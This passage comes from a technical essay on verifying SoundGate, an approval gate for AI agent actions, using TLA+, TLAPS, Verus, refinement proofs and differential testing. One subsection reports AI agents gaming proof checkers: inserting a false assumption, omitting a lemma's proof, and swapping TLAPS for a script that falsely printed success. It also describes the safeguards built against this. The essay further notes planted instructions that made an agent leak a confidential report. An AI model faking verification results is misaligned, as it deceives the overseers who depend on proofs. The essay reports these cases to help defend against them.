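| Compaction ordering | An ordering error in the deletion of a closed run's records | The "proof obligations", with no tool named |

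In section 5.1, on what the gate guarantees, Khan names key reuse and compaction ordering as "the two defects the effort surfaced". In section 5.5, on verification, he also counts two defects but names the double release and the late rejection. In the list of experiments, he credits differential testing with two defects without identifying them. These passages may describe different stages of the work. The late rejection is the only defect that Khan explicitly credits to model checking.

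TLC could also have found the more dangerous double release. In a sketch with that fault, the resubmission puts the effect in both `pending` and `released`, which violates the second part of `Inv` after two steps. Which method finds a fault first can depend on which one the developer happened to run first. The late rejection also shows why an invariant about the gate's records is worth checking as well as its verdicts. A test that only counted releases would have missed the late rejection, because the number of releases was correct.

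### What to leave out of the model

A model has to omit most of the program, or the search would never finish. Even small additions make the search much larger. For example, the release counter that property 3 needs must keep its value after a run closes. A closed run with two keys then has 8 situations instead of 2, and the total for two runs rises from 729 to 1,089. That increase is reasonable because the counter lets the search catch a second release. Including network messages and file formats would add far more situations and, if the code handles them correctly, would not change any verdict.

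Khan's model also omits some details of timing, because it treats each request as a single indivisible step. In the running server, a lock makes this true by letting only one request at a time change the records. Without the lock, two submissions of the same refund could both check the released records before either had updated them, and both could go through. Model checking would not detect this error, because the check and the update are one step in the model.

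Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) faced a similar choice in *RECEIPT*. Their tool watches the commands an agent runs in a terminal, detects when a program is waiting for an answer, and prevents the agent's next keystrokes from accidentally being taken as that answer. Their TLA+ model lets the program exit between almost any two steps, since real programs do. But it treats the tool's last check of the program and the signal that interrupts the program as a single step, so it cannot represent a program that exits between them.

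Yang and colleagues checked seven properties over 499 states with TLC and found no violation. When they removed the protocol's rules to test the check itself, five of the seven properties failed. A test like this guards against vacuity and makes a clean result much more convincing. They also confirmed that the useful actions, such as answering a program that is still running, remained possible.

*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) shows how much can depend on an omission. It proposes an architecture for enforcing changing rules on AI agents, such as a new maximum dose for a cancer drug. Rule updates spread between servers and merge automatically, and each server then prevents its language model from producing a forbidden action. Sharma ran TLC with up to five policy versions and three actions: a safe dose, an unsafe dose and a case for a human to decide. TLC found 324 distinct states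 and no violation.

That number is not much smaller than SoundGate's 729, and the main weakness is what the model leaves out. SoundGate's 729 states include all of its rules for submitting, deciding, cancelling and closing. EHV's 324 states, by Sharma's own account, exclude realistic conflicts between merging updates and simultaneous actions by several agents. Merging is one of the architecture's central mechanisms, and an operator would worry about a conflict in which one server keeps the old dose. The search therefore supports the decision rule on a single server with a settled policy, but provides little evidence about whether every server will have the right policy.

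### Replaying counterexamples on real software

A violation may also come from a mistake in the model, so Zheng and Zhang tested their counterexamples on real software. They studied protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for tool calls. They wrote 11 security principles as TLA+ invariants, for example that closing a session must revoke its credentials. TLC normally stops at the first violation, so they checked each invariant in its own run to get a counterexample for every principle that failed. They found 33 violations across five protocols.

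Their program then converts each counterexample into a test. An adapter translates the model's steps into real calls, such as "open a session" and "close the session", sends them to the software, and checks whether the invariant fails there too. Zheng and Zhang ran 42 live tests, although some of the MCP tests inspected source code instead of sending calls. They say the tests confirmed violations in real implementations, but are withholding the details until the developers have had time to respond.

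Each finding is then classified by where the fault lies. The specification may be too weak, the software may break a sound specification, or both may be at fault. Two more categories cover violations that come from an unjustified assumption in the model and documents too vague to settle the matter. The category determines who has to fix what. Khan's late rejection was a fault in both the software and the model, so he had to change the gate.

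Replay requires a counterexample, so when the search finds none, the developer has no particular sequence to try. The code can still be wrong where the model is right, for instance by looking up a record incorrectly. Khan therefore repeated the exhaustive search on the Rust gate itself for two runs and two keys, comparing the gate's response with the model's for every possible request in all 729 states.

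## Proving the model's properties for any number of runs

Khan's largest search covered four runs, but a busy gate may handle thousands in a day, far too many for TLC to search. A proof by induction covers any number of runs because it considers one step at a time instead of whole sequences of requests. It shows that no step leads from a state that satisfies the invariant to one that violates it.

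### One case for each kind of step

An *inductive invariant* is a condition that holds at the start and still holds after any permitted step from any state that satisfies it. It therefore holds after any number of steps. The invariant in the TLA+ sketch has a verdict clause (no identity is both released and rejected), a pending clause (no pending identity is released or rejected) and a closed-run clause (a closed run has no identities left).

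The initial case is easy, because the empty gate has no identities that could violate a clause. Each of the other cases assumes that the invariant holds before a step and shows that it still holds afterwards:

| Step | Why the invariant still holds |
|---|---|
| `Submit` | The identity is in none of the three sets and its run is open, so adding it to one set violates no clause |
| `Decide` | The identity was pending, so by the pending clause it was neither released nor rejected, and afterwards it is in only one set |
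| `Cancel` | The gate only removes pending identities, which cannot violate a clause |
| `Close` | The gate removes every identity of the run that it closes |
| No change | All records stay the same |

None of these arguments mentions how many runs or keys there are, so the conclusion holds for any number.

### Why a true invariant may not be inductive

The verdict clause is true of the gate, but it is not inductive by itself. If `refund:17` in run A is both rejected and pending, the clause holds because the gate has not released the refund. An approval then adds the refund to the released set while the old rejection remains, and the clause fails.

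The gate can never reach that starting state, but a proof about single steps can rule out a state only if the invariant rules it out. So the proof also needs the pending clause.

With two runs and two keys, there are 65,536 ways to fill the gate's five sets of records. Of these states, 20,736 satisfy the verdict clause and 1,156 satisfy the full invariant, but the gate can reach only 729. In the other 427 states that satisfy the invariant, a cancelled run still has a pending effect. The invariant can include these unreachable states and still be inductive, because every step from them leads to a state that also satisfies it.

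A model checker can test a proposed invariant for this weakness at small sizes by starting from every state that satisfies the invariant instead of from the empty gate. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) give AI agents the same advice in *TLAPS-Bench*, a benchmark of TLA+ proofs.

If a step fails to preserve the invariant, the invariant may be too weak or the step may be wrong. The late rejection that TLC found was a wrong step. It started from a state the gate could reach, with the refund already released, so adding a clause to the invariant could not have made the proof succeed. The prover's error message looks much the same either way, so someone has to work out which problem it is.

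### Closing a run

Closing a run needs the most care, because the gate deletes the records that stop a second release. The release counter described earlier, written here as `count[e]` for effect `e`, keeps its value after the deletion, so it would still show a second release.

A natural first attempt is the claim that every effect with a count above zero is in `released`. `Submit` refuses such effects, so it could never release one again. But `Close` breaks the claim: it deletes (A, `refund:17`) from `released` and leaves the count at one. The claim needs an exception for closed runs:

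```
Remembered == \A e \in Runs \X Keys :
                count[e] > 0 => (e \in released \/ e[1] \in closed)
```

`Close` preserves this version because the run enters `closed` in the same step that its records are removed, and no step reopens a run. `Submit` rejects released identities and closed runs, so any effect it releases had a count of zero beforehand.

Late approvals are the remaining danger. Suppose `Decide` checked only whether the run was cancelled, and closed run A still had a pending entry for a refund the gate had already released. An approval would then release the refund again. The closed-run clause rules out this state by requiring that a closed run have nothing pending.

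In the sketch, `Decide` also refuses closed runs directly, so either protection alone would be enough for approvals. Khan treats the clause as the essential part of his invariant and writes that its purpose is to make the induction work for closing a run.

### The machine-checked proof in TLAPS

The TLA+ Proof System, TLAPS, checks such proofs by machine. The main steps for the gate look like this, without the detailed argument under each:

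```
THEOREM Spec => []Inv
<1>1. Init => Inv
<1>2. Inv /\ [Next]_vars => Inv'
<1>3. QED  BY <1>1, <1>2, PTL DEF Spec
```

The symbol `[]` means "always", and `Inv'` is the invariant after the step. Line `<1>1` is the initial case, and line `<1>2` covers all the steps in the table. The last line uses PTL, a method for temporal logic, to conclude that the invariant always holds.

TLAPS breaks a proof into *obligations*, small claims that other programs can check. According to Cheng and colleagues, these programs include the proof assistant Isabelle and SMT solvers such as Z3. An SMT solver automatically determines whether a logical formula about, for example, numbers or arrays can be true, although it may fail to find an answer for hard formulas.

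TLAPS proved all 68 obligations in Khan's proof, which has a separate lemma for each action. That all were proved matters more than their number, which mostly reflects how finely he divided the argument.

The proof and the TLC search use the same specification, so there is no need to check that the searched model and the proved model agree. TLC gives the constants `Runs` and `Keys` specific finite values, while TLAPS leaves them arbitrary. The proof also avoids the search's 1-in-550 risk of a fingerprint collision. However, a mistake in the shared specification affects both results, so Khan presents his model checks and proofs as covering one model at increasing scope, not as independent verifications.

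### Specifications and proofs in Verus

Khan also proved the four properties in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs introduced in *Verus* (2023). Developers write specifications and proofs in Rust syntax, next to the program. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) illustrates Verus's three kinds of function with prime numbers: a `spec` function defines what a prime is, a `proof` function proves that no even number above two is prime, and an ordinary function computes whether a given number is prime. The `spec` and `proof` functions are *ghost code*, which Verus checks and removes before compilation, so they do not slow the program down.

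The following sketch, which is not Khan's code, proves the `Decide` case for a single identity in an open run:

```
struct Record { released: bool, rejected: bool, pending: bool }

spec fn inv(s: Record) -> bool {
    &&& !(s.released && s.rejected)
    &&& s.pending ==> !s.released && !s.rejected
}

spec fn decide(s: Record, approved: bool) -> Record {
    if !s.pending { s }
    else if approved { Record { released: true, pending: false, ..s } }
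    else { Record { rejected: true, pending: false, ..s } }
}

proof fn decide_preserves_inv(s: Record, approved: bool)
    requires inv(s),
    ensures inv(decide(s, approved)),
{ }
```

The `requires` line contains the proof's assumptions, and the `ensures` line contains its conclusion. Verus turns the two into a formula and uses Z3 to check whether any record and answer could satisfy the assumptions but violate the conclusion. Z3 can rule this out without intermediate steps, so the proof's body is empty. Harder proofs need such steps in the body.

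Deleting the pending line from `inv` would bring back the earlier counterexample, and Verus would report an error at the `ensures` line. In the Verus tutorial, adding one false claim to a correct example changes the final line of output from "1 verified, 0 errors" to "0 verified, 1 errors". Verus marks the claim that failed but does not give a counterexample (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, *TLA-Verus*, 2026), so the developer has to find the offending state.

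Verus can also reject a true claim. The tutorial has a function that multiplies a number by eight, and Verus at first cannot prove that it turns 10 into 80. Verus checks each function separately, and the only information it uses about the others is what their `ensures` lines state. Once the developer adds an `ensures` line stating that the result is eight times the input, Verus accepts the claim.

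For SoundGate, Verus reported 11 verified items and no errors. The proofs cover a model whose steps mirror the Rust code line by line. Verus can also verify executable Rust, as it does for the multiplication function, but Khan did not verify the deployed gate this way. He would first have had to describe to Verus the Rust standard library collections in which the gate keeps its records. If the deployed gate looked up an effect by its key and ignored the run, all 11 items would still pass.

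### Proofs that succeed but mean little

The `assume` statement in Verus accepts a claim without proof, and developers use it as a placeholder in unfinished work. After `assume(false)`, Verus can prove any claim, and the tutorial uses it to "prove" that 2 + 2 = 5. The `external_body` marker makes Verus accept a function's specification without checking its code. This is reasonable for a library that nobody plans to verify, but it can also hide the fact that the hardest part is unproven. Verus can still report zero errors in both cases, so a reviewer should search for `assume` and `external_body` before trusting the result. The reviewer must also trust Verus itself, which its developers do not intend to verify.

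A proof can also be sound while the statement it proves is too weak or wrong. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software in Ada/SPARK, a programming language designed for verification, and proved it correct. A transposed key derivation and an encoder that was right for only one set of parameters both passed every proof obligation. Only known test values, exchanges with other implementations, or human review of the specification revealed such defects.

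*Pre-QED* (2026) describes this problem at a much larger scale. An AI pipeline produced proofs for 239 entry points in 123 software libraries, using existing fuzz harnesses as specifications. A fuzz harness is a small program that feeds a library many generated inputs to try to crash it. Its author never meant it as a full description of correct behaviour, and it may exercise only one sequence of calls, so the proof may cover less than a user would reasonably expect from the label "verified".

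Lastly, the model may be wrong. Strelbytska and colleagues asked an AI agent to prove that a protocol for electing a leader among servers never elects two leaders in the same term. The agent replied that the property was false and gave a ten-step counterexample. A second agent reviewed the first one's work and found that the model did not permit even the first step, because it required one variable to have two values at once.

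The first agent then proved the property, but only because a similar contradiction prevented any server in a cluster of two or more from becoming a candidate. Such a cluster could never elect a leader, so it could not have two. The reachability check described earlier would have exposed the mistake if it had been used to test whether any server can win an election.

### How far AI can write the proofs

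*Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (December 2025) used language models to split a TLA+ claim into smaller ones until TLAPS could prove each, but its benchmark supplied the inductive invariants. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that AI would make verification mainstream. His main reason was that a language model's mistakes in writing proofs do little harm, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again.

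Less than a year later, Strelbytska and colleagues ran such a process on TLA+ specifications from public code repositories. They collected 16,459 pairs of a specification and a property, and translated them into Verus in two ways:

| Translator | Usable problems | Attempted | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 5,160 | 5,160 | 3,094 |
| Language model | 12,352 | 500 | 492 |

The sample of 500 came entirely from problems that the agent had already proved in the rule-based translation, so 492 out of 500 is not a success rate for the whole collection. A proof in the sample cost about $2. The 3,094 out of 5,160, or 60 percent, is more informative, although some of the unproved properties may be false. Strelbytska and colleagues say that they cannot reliably separate those from properties that are true but too hard to prove. They also do not guarantee that a translation means the same as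 its TLA+ original, so a correct proof may be about a slightly different system.

Cheng and colleagues avoided translation and had agents write TLAPS proofs directly. Their benchmark has 265 properties from 95 specifications, and they tested OpenAI's models on 70 of the hardest. The agents had to find the invariants themselves. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, proving 31 of the 70 within three tries each. This cost $329 in total, or about $11 per proved property.

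Most failed attempts were incomplete proofs, typically because the agent had not found a strong enough invariant or had not connected its lemmas to the goal. The choice of invariant mattered greatly for ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote roughly 13,000 lines about message queues and synchronisation without proving either of two properties about leaders. GPT-6 Astra proved both with a compact invariant that treated every vote and every acknowledgement in transit as a claim of support for a leader.

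The 70 properties are hard partly because Cheng and colleagues retire any that leading models can prove. The retired set includes locks, resource allocators and two-phase commit, many of them in specifications of 50 to 200 lines. SoundGate's rules are of similar size, so an agent could probably now write a proof like Khan's with little help. Khan's four properties are also all safety properties, which helps because liveness properties were the hardest type across the eleven language models that Strelbytska and colleagues compared.

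The two groups disagree about what TLAPS can prove. Strelbytska and colleagues say one reason they moved to Verus is that TLAPS cannot prove arbitrary temporal properties. Cheng and colleagues call this a misunderstanding, and their agents used TLAPS to prove all 15 properties of a memory protocol, including liveness.

### Agents that cheat the checker

Kleppmann's argument assumes that the agent cannot interfere with the checker or change the theorem. Cheng and colleagues observed agents trying both. One agent added an assumption equivalent to "false", from which the theorem followed immediately. Another relied on a lemma whose proof it had left out. A third replaced the TLAPS program with a script that checked nothing and printed "All 214 obligations proved".

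Their system therefore makes the specification read-only, rejects new assumptions and requires a proof of every lemma that the theorem depends on. It also rechecks the final proof in an environment that the agent has never touched. Strelbytska and colleagues take similar precautions in Verus. One program confirms that the agent has not altered the problem, and another rejects any new `assume`, `external_body` or similar marker. The agent also works under an account that cannot approve its proofs.

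### What remains for people

Few projects used to attempt proofs because they were so expensive. The seL4 operating-system kernel took roughly twenty person-years to verify, according to *Pre-QED*. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents verified xv6, a much smaller teaching kernel, for less than $3,000 in subscriptions plus the cost of cloud computers. *The Prover Is the Judge* estimates that the cost of its kind of assurance fell by a factor of 20 to 40.

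The xv6 project still took 6,058 prompts from people, and even with proofs that take less work, people must decide what to prove. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first specify how a program should behave. For a gate, people must decide whether the four properties match what an operator expects from Reject, and which details the model can safely omit.

Agents can help find mistakes in a specification. While preparing their benchmark, Cheng and colleagues found 46 specification issues. In one, an agent discovered that a model of the MongoDB database let a single transaction use two routers with different read times, which broke the isolation between transactions. The model checker had missed this because its configuration had only one router. Someone who understands the database has to decide whether to correct the model or the design.

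Agents also tend to neglect design. *Vero* (2026) asked agents to write programs and prove them correct. The agents settled on an implementation early, and when a proof got stuck, they kept working on it instead of restructuring the code to make it easier to prove. SoundGate's proofs are short largely because its core consists of a few sets of records and four kinds of request, and a developer has to choose such a simple design before starting the proofs.

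## Proving that the running code refines the model

SoundGate's TLC searches and its TLAPS and Verus proofs cover a model, not the deployed Rust program, so they would miss a mistake in how the program looks up its records. A refinement proof shows that every step of the program corresponds to a step the model permits, so the safety properties proved for the model also hold for the program.

### Forward simulation

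The usual way to prove refinement is *forward simulation*. It starts with a relation R between model states and code states, where R(m, c) means that the code state c represents the model state m. Moon and Varshney set three conditions, given here in the gate's terms:

1. The starting states are related: R(m₀, c₀).
2. Suppose R(m, c) holds and a request takes the code from c to c′ with some verdict. Then the same request can take the model from m to some state m′ with a matching verdict, and R(m′, c′) holds.
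3. Whenever two steps match in this way and the model's step is safe, the code's step is safe too.

Condition 2 takes most of the work because it needs an argument for every path through the code, such as submitting an effect that needs approval. Khan's code stores held effects in a map from each identity to the effect's details, while the TLA+ sketch has only a set of identities. A natural choice is for R to hold when the code's five collections contain the same identities and runs as the model's five sets, whatever else the code stores with them.

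Suppose the code and model are in any two states related by R, and the agent submits `refund:17` in run A. The code reaches the line that stores a new held effect only if run A is neither cancelled nor closed and the refund is not already released, rejected or pending. By R, the same is true in the model, so the model can take its `Submit` step.

| | Code | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The map has no entry for (A, `refund:17`) | (A, `refund:17`) is not in `pending` |
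| Step | Insert an entry and return "held" | Add (A, `refund:17`) to `pending` |
| After | The map has one more entry | `pending` has one more identity |

Both sides have gained the same identity and nothing else has changed, so R still holds. If the refund needs no approval, the argument is the same with `released` in place of `pending`. If the code refuses the request, its records do not change and the model stays in its current state, so R holds there too. These cases cover every path through `submit`.

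The argument relies on two facts about Rust's map: a lookup succeeds exactly when the entry is present, and an insertion doesn't change the other entries. Both are obvious to a programmer, but a verifier can use them only if they are stated explicitly.

Now suppose the code stored held effects under the key alone, so that run B's `issue_refund` overwrote run A's. The code's only held effect would belong to A before the step and to B after it. The proof would fail at this step because the model has no step that makes this change, since `Submit` only adds to `pending` and the other steps only remove from it.

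The proof sometimes needs an invariant of the code in addition to R. For example, each held effect contains its own run and key, and the proof may require that these match the identity under which the code stored the effect. The proof treats a whole call to `submit` as one step, which SoundGate's lock justifies, as it does for the TLA+ model.

### Why safety carries over

Together, the three conditions imply that a run of the code of any length is safe. By condition 1, the code's first state is related to the model's first state. By condition 2, each code step has a matching model step, so the model has a complete run with the same requests. That run is safe because the model's proof covers every sequence of requests, and by condition 3 the code's run is then safe too. Moon and Varshney prove this as a general theorem and check it in Dafny.

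Every step the code takes must match a step in the model, but the code doesn't have to take every step the model allows. A program that refuses every action therefore refines the TLA+ sketch, because the model always allows a step that changes nothing. A stricter proof would also require the code to return the verdict that SoundGate's rules prescribe, which would rule out a gate that refuses actions the rules permit.

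The conditions cover verdicts as well as states because a relation that covers only records could miss a second release, as the three-part invariant does.

### Two precedents and their cost

In *IronFleet* (2015), Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues combined TLA+-style refinement between state machines with Hoare logic, which proves what holds before and after each piece of code runs. They verified the implementations of two distributed systems, a key-value store and a library for replicating a service across servers. Developing the method and building both systems took 3.7 person-years. The proofs cover liveness as well as safety, but not the client program.

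The seL4 kernel took far more work, about 25 person-years in total according to the research group Trustworthy Systems. That includes design, implementation and a good deal of new research. The 200,000-line proof was written by hand and checked by the proof assistant Isabelle. It covered 7,500 lines of C, but did not cover the kernel's assembly code or another 1,200 lines of C that start the system.

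Few teams could spend that much on a gate, but a gate is also much smaller than a kernel. Recent projects have taken three routes to a proof about running code: compiling verified source, running the proved functions directly, and rewriting an existing engine in a language designed for verification. (Dafny can also check an agent's plan before it runs, as He, Desai and colleagues do in *SOTERIA* (2026), but this proves nothing about the gate's code.)

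### Compiling verified source: PocketFlow

PocketFlow is a very small agent framework that runs an agent as a graph. Each node produces an action, and the framework follows the edge with that action's label. Moon and Varshney verified this loop for four kinds of action. Their policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace, call only listed tools, and take only a limited number of steps.

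In the proof, an abstract specification describes the policy, a state machine describes the loop, and an executable Dafny program implements the state machine. Dafny checks that each refines the one before it, and its compiler then turns the program into Python. The guarantee therefore applies to the generated Python, not to the PocketFlow package that developers already use.

Language models wrote the specification, the state machine and the proofs in a seven-phase pipeline:

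1. Explore the framework's source and list what each path through the loop must do.
2. Write down the interface of the nodes.
3. Generate the specification, the relation R and an invariant.
4. Check the specification for emptiness.
5. Run Dafny.
6. Classify any failure.
7. Repair the proof file and go back to phase 4.

Moon and Varshney ran this four times on two example agents. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, and Dafny verified each path in under three seconds. This took little effort compared with IronFleet, but with only four kinds of action, there was also much less to verify.

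A language model that can see the code may write a specification that merely describes what the code does. Unsafe code would then satisfy its own specification. To prevent this, the pipeline derives the safety property from the interface and a trusted template, without access to the implementation. It then checks that the specification is valid Dafny. It also checks that the proof fails after the pipeline removes most of the invariant and empties the lemmas, and that the proof fails after a language model inserts a plausible mistake.

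In a comparison run, all three of these checks passed a property that restricted nothing. One of the example agents reads documents from an approved list, but the template had fields only for file reads and tool calls. Moon and Varshney let the language model see the implementation while it wrote the property. Because document reads did not fit the template, the language model left the list of tool calls permanently empty. "Every tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no tool calls, and the agent could read any document. Without access to the code, the language model had recorded document reads as tool calls, so the property did restrict them.

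A reachability check would have caught this, and Moon and Varshney propose adding one.

### Running the proved functions: Agenra and LeanGuard

Lean is both a proof assistant and a programming language, so a developer can prove a theorem about a function and then run that same function as the gate. The developer does not need to write a second version by hand, which could differ from the proved one.

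*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a gate of this kind for permissions that an agent uses up, such as the right to send one e-mail. A compiled Lean core checks each call and deducts it from the agent's quota before Python runs the tool. Workflows of three to five calls took a median of 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds, up to twice as long as with a Python version.

Their main concern is what happens when a developer changes the permissions. Suppose an agent may delete objects A and B once each, and the gate charges each deletion to the first permission that fits:

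| Permissions, in order | Delete A, then B | Delete A twice |
|---|---|---|
| B once; A once | Allowed | Refused |
| A or B once; A once | Refused | Allowed |
| B once; A once; A once | Allowed | Allowed |

In the second row, the first permission is wider. Deleting A now uses it up and leaves none for B. The change breaks a legitimate task and permits a forbidden one.

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues detect such losses with a forward simulation between the old and new permissions. Every charge that succeeds under the old permissions must have a matching charge that succeeds under the new ones, and the quotas that remain after both charges must still be related. By the same induction as before, every sequence of calls that used to work still works. This simulation protects usefulness, but safety needs a separate check. For example, the last row of the table passes the simulation but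 lets the agent delete A twice.

In a test with 51 revisions, the method certified all 21 that preserved the required tasks and none of the 30 that broke one. The developers wrote these revisions themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would do on changes from real projects. They also tried one real change, in which the app builder Dyad raised a free quota from five messages to ten. The method certified it, but only for messages that succeed. Dyad refunds the quota when a message fails, whereas Agenra does not.

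Rules in LeanGuard can refer to past events, for instance by requiring that the agent looked up an order before changing it. Sankar and colleagues define what each rule means in LeanLTL, a Lean library for temporal logic, separately from the function that evaluates rules at run time. They then prove that for every possible history the function returns "true" exactly when the rule holds. This is stronger than one-directional refinement because it excludes wrongful refusals as well as wrongful approvals, as judged by the written policy.

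The proof covers the whole decision, including how it handles errors. Suppose a rule permits a refund if the order has not already been refunded, but the order's status is missing. An evaluator could treat "already refunded" as false and allow the refund. LeanGuard treats missing data as an error and refuses the call.

Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen language models on 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Without the gate, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 task runs. With the gate they carried out none, as they must, since it only passes on calls that it has admitted. The cost in completed tasks depended on how the gate refused:

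| | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No gate | 72.7% |
| Gate, refusal only | 68.9% |
| Gate, refusal with the broken rule and a hint | 70.9% |

With the gate and hints, the success rate fell by 7.9 percentage points on retail tasks and rose slightly on airline and telecom tasks, but the overall difference from no gate was not statistically significant. The much larger loss under the read-only permissions described earlier came from a stricter policy enforced by the same proved evaluator, so operators can't use a proof that a gate follows its policy to predict how much the policy will reduce task success.

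A proof does not always change the measured protection. In Agenra's trials, planted instructions made an unprotected Qwen agent send a confidential report in 15 of 20 runs. Agenra and a guard that its developers had written by hand both reduced this to zero. The original Agenra policy did not specify which tool had to produce the message body, so in a replay of recorded calls it admitted five that the hand-written guard refused. The developers then added the missing rule.

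### Rewriting a production engine: Amazon

Amazon Web Services' authorization engine decides whether a customer's policies permit a request. More than 200 services together call it over a billion times a second. In *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe how they replaced the engine with a verified one over four years.

The team first considered proving the existing Java code correct, but the available tools did not handle its exceptions and mutable data structures well. They instead wrote a new engine in Dafny and compiled it to Java. The specification consists of short functions that favour clarity over speed. Each has a faster counterpart in the implementation, with a proof that the two return the same answer for every input. For example, the specification of wildcard matching (deciding whether `photo-*.jpg` fits a file name) is a few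 lines long but can take exponential time. The fast version is 220 lines long, and half of those lines exist only to help the proof.

This is simpler than proving refinement for a gate like SoundGate. The engine receives all the policies with each request and keeps no records between them, so the proof compares two answers instead of two histories. It still needs a counterpart to R, which here converts a Java string or list into the mathematical sequence it represents.

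| Part of the new engine | Lines |
|---|---|
| Specification and proofs | 11,570 |
| Assumptions about Java's library | 1,557 |
| Implementation in Dafny | 2,751 |
| Generated Java | 3,303 |

That is about five lines of specification and proof for each line of implementation. For comparison, Chakarov and colleagues give a ratio of 20 to 1 for the first version of seL4. The team divided its time about equally between specification, proof and implementation, the compiler, and testing.

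The proofs were also hard to maintain. At one stage, most changes to the code or the tools broke at least one proof, even when the two were unrelated, which delayed deployments by up to 14 days. The team reduced the number of fragile proof obligations from 41 to 4 by making its least stable proofs rely less on automatic search.

Before launch, the new engine ran beside the old one on live requests without affecting the answers customers received. The team compared the two on 0.1 percent of requests at first and eventually on all of them. They found seven mismatches, all of which came from the specification. In one case, the team had decided to ignore milliseconds in dates because policy changes take seconds to spread, but the old engine's answer sometimes depended on the milliseconds.

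After eight versions, the old and new engines agreed on 10¹⁵ requests, about 12 days of traffic at a billion requests a second. Amazon switched to the new engine in early 2024, and it is about three times as fast as the old one.

The proof could not have found any of those seven mismatches, because it showed only that the code matched the specification. Amazon could find them because it had an old engine whose behaviour was correct by definition. A new gate for AI agents usually has no such predecessor, so its developers have to find mistakes in the specification by methods described earlier, such as checking that legitimate actions can pass.

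### What each proof leaves unproved

All four systems contain parts that their proofs take on trust:

| System | What runs | Unproved parts |
|---|---|---|
| PocketFlow | Python generated from Dafny | Dafny's verifier and compiler; the code that turns a language model's output into an action; timing and concurrency |
| Agenra | Compiled Lean, called from Python | The translation of policies in Python; the messages between Python and Lean; Lean's compiler; whether Python runs exactly the call that Lean checked |
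| LeanGuard | Compiled Lean, called by a host program | The adapter that reads the database; the conversion of a conversation into a record of consent |
| Amazon's engine | Java generated from Dafny | The assumptions about Java's library; the team's own compiler; Dafny's verifier |

The policy belongs in every row, since no proof can show that the rules are the ones an operator wants. Agenra also has some theorems about simplified companion models instead of the functions that run, and its developers list those theorems separately. A buyer who hears that a gate is "verified in Lean" should ask which functions the theorems are about.

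Errors do occur in these unproved parts. Amazon wrote its own compiler because the standard one produced slow Java that its authorization experts could not easily review. Tests with randomly generated programs then found several bugs in the new compiler, and the team fixed them.

A fault in how LeanGuard's adapter handled price precision caused 72 of the 1,702 refusals on τ²-bench. Those errors were safe, since they only blocked calls. Errors in consent are more dangerous. In the experiments, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen, and an audit found that it had sometimes recorded consent incorrectly. In those cases, the proved evaluator worked correctly but its input was wrong.

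### What SoundGate would need

Khan stopped short of a refinement proof because Verus would first need a description of Rust's standard collections. Instead, he connected the model to the code mainly with tests, much as the developers of Amazon's newer engine Cedar did. He also tried Kani, a tool that checks Rust code exhaustively up to a size limit, but it got stuck in the internals of the standard collections before it reached the gate's own rules.

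The Kani result supports Khan's point about that method, but the obstacle for Verus looks smaller than he suggests. A proof needs only a description of what each collection does, such as "after an insertion, the map contains this entry and all the old ones", and not of how it works inside. Amazon's team wrote such descriptions for the parts of Java's library that it used, in about 1,500 lines. By 2025, Verus's library, vstd, included descriptions of the basic operations on Rust's `HashMap` and `HashSet`. For many types of key, the developer still has to assume explicitly that hashing and equality behave consistently.

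These descriptions are assumptions, so a wrong one could invalidate the whole proof. But Khan already lists the standard collections among the parts he trusts without verification, so assuming that their descriptions are correct would add little to what he trusts. The proof would then cover how the gate uses the collections, which only tests and bounded checks cover now.

The main theorem for `submit` could look like this, with the body left out:

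```
fn submit(&mut self, e: Effect) -> (v: Verdict)
    requires old(self).inv(),
    ensures
        self.inv(),
        self@ == spec_submit(old(self)@, e).state,
        v == spec_submit(old(self)@, e).verdict,
```

`self@` is the model state that the gate's records represent, so it serves as R, and `old(self)` is the gate before the call. `spec_submit` is the model's rule for submissions, which Khan has already written in some form for his existing proofs. The last two lines state condition 2 of the forward simulation, that the code's new state and verdict must both match the model's.

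The gate would need similar theorems for `decide`, `cancel` and `close`, and one for its empty starting state. The theorems for `cancel` and `close` would probably be the hardest to prove, because they must show that the code removes every entry that belongs to a run and no others. The four safety properties would then follow from Khan's existing proofs.

The work seems feasible because the core is so small and AI agents can now write much longer proofs. The proof would still cover only the sequential core, leaving out the lock, the network server, the code that reads requests and the log that restores records after a crash. Khan calls a refinement proof down to the network socket the natural next step.

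## Testing the deployed code against the model

Khan used *differential conformance testing* instead of a refinement proof, running an executable version of SoundGate's model beside the deployed Rust code, sending both the same requests and comparing the two after each request. This method needs no formal description of Rust's collections, because the real collections run during the test. But it covers only the requests sent, so its value depends heavily on how well the developer chooses them.

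### The procedure

1. Make the model executable, as a program that takes a request and returns a verdict and updated records.
2. Generate a sequence of requests, called a *trace*, and start both sides with no records.
3. Send the next request to both sides.
4. Compare the two verdicts and all five collections of records before sending another request.
5. If anything differs, stop, shorten the trace and work out which side is at fault.

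The test program, or *harness*, is essentially a short loop. This sketch is not Khan's code, but it uses the sizes of his main run:

```
for _ in range(200_000):
    gate, model = Gate(), Model()
    for _ in range(60):
        request = random_request(runs=8, keys=6)
        assert gate.handle(request) == model.handle(request)
        assert gate.records() == model.records()
```

If the gate still had the double-release defect, the loop would stop at the second of these requests:

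| Request | Model | Code with the defect |
|---|---|---|
| Submit `refund:17` in run A, approval needed | Held | Held |
| Submit it again, approval flag off | Held | Released, with the old pending entry still there |

A random trace would probably have dozens of irrelevant requests around these two. To remove them, a shrinking program deletes some requests, runs the code and the model again from the start, and keeps the shorter trace if they still disagree. It repeats this until any further deletion would remove the disagreement. This works well for a gate like SoundGate because the same requests always produce the same result.

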